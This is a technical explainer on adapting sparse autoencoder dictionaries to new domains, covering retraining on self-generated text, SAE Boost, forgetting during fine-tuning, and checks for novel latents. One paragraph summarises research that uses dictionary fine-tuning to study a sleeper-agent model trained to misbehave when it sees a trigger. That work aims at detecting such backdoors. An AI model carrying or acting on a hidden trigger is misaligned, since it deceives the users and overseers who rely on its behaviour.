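The main difficulty with retraining on the model's own text to close a coverage gap is that text generated freely rarely matches the target distribution. In 121 million tokens sampled from Gemma 2B, the samples' first tokens covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary, and few samples would resemble a hospital note. In tests by Lim and colleagues, dictionaries retrained on the model's own text had a higher (worse) delta loss than dictionaries fine-tuned on the target in all 12 settings, and did better than the unchanged dictionary in only six.

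The method could still help when a hospital can't release its notes. Each sample could start from a typical opening line of a note, or come from a model fine-tuned on notes. Cho and colleagues suggest a related use for biology and robotics models whose data are expensive, but tested neither idea.

### A second dictionary for the error

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* proposes SAE Boost, which leaves the old dictionary unchanged and trains a small second one on the old one's reconstruction error.

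1. Run the old dictionary on target activations and compute the error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$ for each.

2. Train a second dictionary to predict this error from the activation. With $K$ latents that have activations $g_j(x)$ and directions $u_j$, its output and loss are

$$\hat{e}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} g_j(x)\,u_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

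where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is a sparsity penalty.

3. Add the two outputs, so that $x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}(x)$.

The second dictionary has no constant vector, so on any token where none of its latents fire, $\hat{e}(x)$ is zero and the old reconstruction is unchanged. Because both encoders read the same activation, the two dictionaries can also run as a single dictionary with $M + K$ latents.

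In the toy example where the dictionary has latents for the first, second and fourth concepts but the target contains the third, a second dictionary with one latent could learn the third concept and reduce the target error from 1.80 to zero. The latent for the fourth concept would keep its meaning.

The researchers trained a general dictionary with about 50 active latents per token on layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B. They also trained second dictionaries with 1,024 latents, about five of them active on average, each on a billion tokens from one domain. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole general dictionary on each domain. The table shows the variance explained on the domain and on general web text, where the original general dictionary explains 71.9%.

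| Domain | Old dictionary | With a second dictionary | Fully fine-tuned | General text, with a second dictionary | General text, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 71.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 71.9% | 51.5% |

The fully fine-tuned dictionary is the same size as the old one and has a similar L0 on the domain, so it can serve as the reference. Relative to it, the coverage gap is about 27 points on chemistry, 37 on Russian and 16 on the debates. The second dictionary closes 55%, 72% and 52% of the gap, respectively.

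With a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were similar on chemistry (from 55.1% to 70.2%) and the debates (from 66.8% to 75.6%). They were much smaller on Russian (from 65.7% to 71.3%), which the Llama dictionary already represented better. Among seven languages tested on Qwen, Japanese started with the lowest explained variance, which rose from 34.8% to 69.5%.

Raising the second dictionary's average from 5 to 50 active latents increased the explained variance on the debates only from 77.4% to 79.8%, still well short of 85%. Closing the rest of the gap may take more than 1,024 new latents. Some of the gap may also come from old latents that fit the target badly, which this method doesn't correct.

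The pair has 1,024 more latents than the old dictionary and a slightly higher L0, so extra capacity may explain some of the gains. A useful control would be a second dictionary of the same size trained on the old one's errors on web text. If that lowered the error on the UN debates nearly as much, little of the improvement would come from training on the new domain.

### What gets forgotten

Full fine-tuning reduced explained variance on general text by 20 to 27 points, even though the dictionary used more latents there. Its L0 on general text rose from 50 to 81 after training on the debates and to 95 after training on chemistry.

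This pattern suggests how forgetting happens. A latent that never fires on the target gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a latent for recipes could remain unchanged after fine-tuning on hospital notes. The damage must come from latents that do fire on the target. Training adjusts their directions and encoders for the new text, and the loss does not penalize them for firing in the wrong places on the old text. Training schemes that push silent latents to fire again, like the one Gao and colleagues use, would add to the damage by repurposing the recipe latent.

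Mixing source text into the fine-tuning data, or stopping early, reduces forgetting but worsens performance on the target domain. In the SAE Boost paper's experiments on the debates, SAE Boost gave a better combination of general and domain performance than several such compromises.

A second dictionary can still worsen the reconstruction of general text if it is trained on too few tokens. With fewer than 100 million, it lowered explained variance on that text by up to 31%, but after about 200 million the reduction was below 1%. The likely cause is again that the training data contain no source text, so poorly trained latents fire on web pages where they have nothing to correct. Few hospitals have 200 million tokens of notes. Adding some web text to the second dictionary's training data might reduce the amount of notes needed, though the experiments don't test this.

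Second dictionaries for different domains can also be used at the same time. With all three active, explained variance on each domain stayed within about a point of its value when only that domain's dictionary was added, and it fell by less than a point on general text.

A simpler alternative is to add 1,024 new latents to the old dictionary and train only those. This did slightly better than SAE Boost on chemistry and Russian and about as well on the debates, but it used more active latents (71 versus 62 on Russian) and lost up to about one point on general text. The two methods are similar, and the choice between them matters much less than freezing the old latents.

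### Lower error without new concepts

A researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, compared three of these methods on Gemma 2B, using 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks in each of several subjects. The researcher fine-tuned a general dictionary that had 16 latents per activation dimension, trained a small dictionary with two latents per dimension on the textbooks alone, and trained another of the same small size on the general dictionary's error, as in SAE Boost.

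Fine-tuning and the small stand-alone dictionary gave a marginally lower model loss on the textbooks than the second dictionary. But fine-tuning barely changed the latents. They fired about as often on web text as before, and their directions had hardly moved, especially in the encoder. The passages that activated each latent most strongly were therefore the same, and a reader would have given the latents the same descriptions. Fine-tuning made many general latents fit physics or biology slightly better but produced no recognisable latents for either subject.

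For example, suppose a latent for "medication" fires with a strength of 10 whenever a note names a drug. The notes name three drugs equally often, and the model represents each one with a strength of 3 along its own direction, perpendicular to the others and to "medication". A dictionary without latents for the individual drugs has a squared error of 9 on each of these tokens. Tilting the medication latent towards the average of the three drugs, so that it also adds 1 along each of their directions when it fires, reduces the squared error to 6. On a token that names the first drug, the error is then 2 along that drug's direction and −1 along each of the other two.

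The error has fallen by a third, and the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.985. The latent still fires on every drug name and doesn't distinguish between drugs.

One result from SAE Boost fits this account. The paper also tested adding to the old dictionary the 1,024 latents that had changed most during full fine-tuning. This raised the explained variance on chemistry from 57.1% to only 59.0%, while the fully fine-tuned dictionary reached 83.7%. So the gain from fine-tuning may have been spread over many small changes. Double counting could also explain part of the failure, since a changed latent and its original would often fire on the same tokens, making their combined contribution too large.

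Fine-tuning can change existing latents. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, fine-tuned a dictionary with 256,000 latents to find what had changed in a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so the cosine similarity between its directions before and after fine-tuning measures how far it has rotated. A control experiment used an ordinary pretrained model to include the new text without the new behaviour. Sleeper-agent text made up only 1% of the training mix and included a hostile phrase repeated many times.

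Many latents rotated a long way even in the control. Claude judged 17% of those that rotated most to be related to the new text, compared with 3% of a random sample. But most of the related ones fired on single words of the repeated phrase, and some also fired on unrelated text, such as the word "my" in a poem. Fine-tuning produced new latents, but they represented the wording of the new text more than any concept behind it. The result may differ from the one for the textbooks because this text was so repetitive. When a phrase is repeated hundreds of times, it becomes worthwhile to have a latent for each of its words.

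Muhamed and colleagues provide the best evidence that fine-tuning can restore missing concepts. They used dictionaries to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. One dictionary was deliberately incomplete, with only 4,096 of the original 32,768 latents. When they removed its gender-related latents, the classifier's accuracy was 48.6% on the group of people it classified least accurately. After they fine-tuned the dictionary on 8 million tokens of related text, this accuracy rose to 78.8%, slightly above the 76.0% they got with the full dictionary before fine-tuning.

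The small dictionary must have regained usable latents for gender. But gender is an easy concept, and Marks has since noted that deleting gendered words also works well on this task. Fine-tuning helped only partly with harmful intent, a harder concept, in tests by Smith and colleagues.

### Checking for new concepts

The textbook comparison used three checks that work for any adapted dictionary: novelty, rarity and blind rating.

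The cosine similarity between a new latent and the most similar old one measures novelty, with lower similarity meaning greater novelty. It is worth computing for encoders as well as decoders, because the encoder determines when a latent fires. The latents from SAE Boost were less similar to the old ones than those from the other methods. For a chemistry latent about oxygen, the three nearest old latents concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk.

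A low cosine alone is weak evidence, though. Two dictionaries trained on identical text with different seeds often share fewer than half their latents, so a dictionary trained from scratch on the target may have many unfamiliar latents regardless of what it learned. A fairer baseline is a dictionary trained the same way on more source text.

A latent can also look new when it only combines old ones. If its direction is the sum of four perpendicular old directions of equal length, its cosine with each is 0.5. Rebuilding the new direction from a few old ones, as in the test for refusal, would reveal this.

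A new latent is rare if it seldom fires on source text. By the frequency argument, the concepts a dictionary lacks are mostly rare in its source, so latents for them should fire rarely there and much more often on the target. In the textbook comparison, the second dictionary's latents were typically much rarer on web text than those of the other two dictionaries. But a latent for a textbook's page headings would be just as rare, so someone still has to read the text the latents fire on.

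Two people rated random latents from the second dictionary and the small stand-alone one without knowing which dictionary each came from. They read the textbook and web passages that activated each latent most, then scored the latent 0 if it was unrelated to the subject, 1 if it was loosely related and 2 if it was specific. The second dictionary's latents scored higher for both mathematics and biology. The raters also marked 22 of its 200 latents as especially good, compared with 7 of 200 from the stand-alone dictionary. The fine-tuned dictionary was not rated because its latents looked identical to the old ones.

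Automated scores are a poor substitute for this kind of reading. They usually measure how well a language model can use a description of a latent to predict where it fires, and that has little to do with the target domain. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, the general latent for "often" scored 0.98 and the medical latent for taste scored 0.94.

The scores also don't track the loss. Muhamed and colleagues found that SAEs fine-tuned on retrieved physics text predicted the next token better than the baseline, but that descriptions of their latents were no more accurate. SAE Boost's latents did score higher than the general dictionary's, averaging 0.75 against 0.67. However, the researchers scored the new latents on chemistry text and the old ones on web pages, so some of the difference may come from the text.
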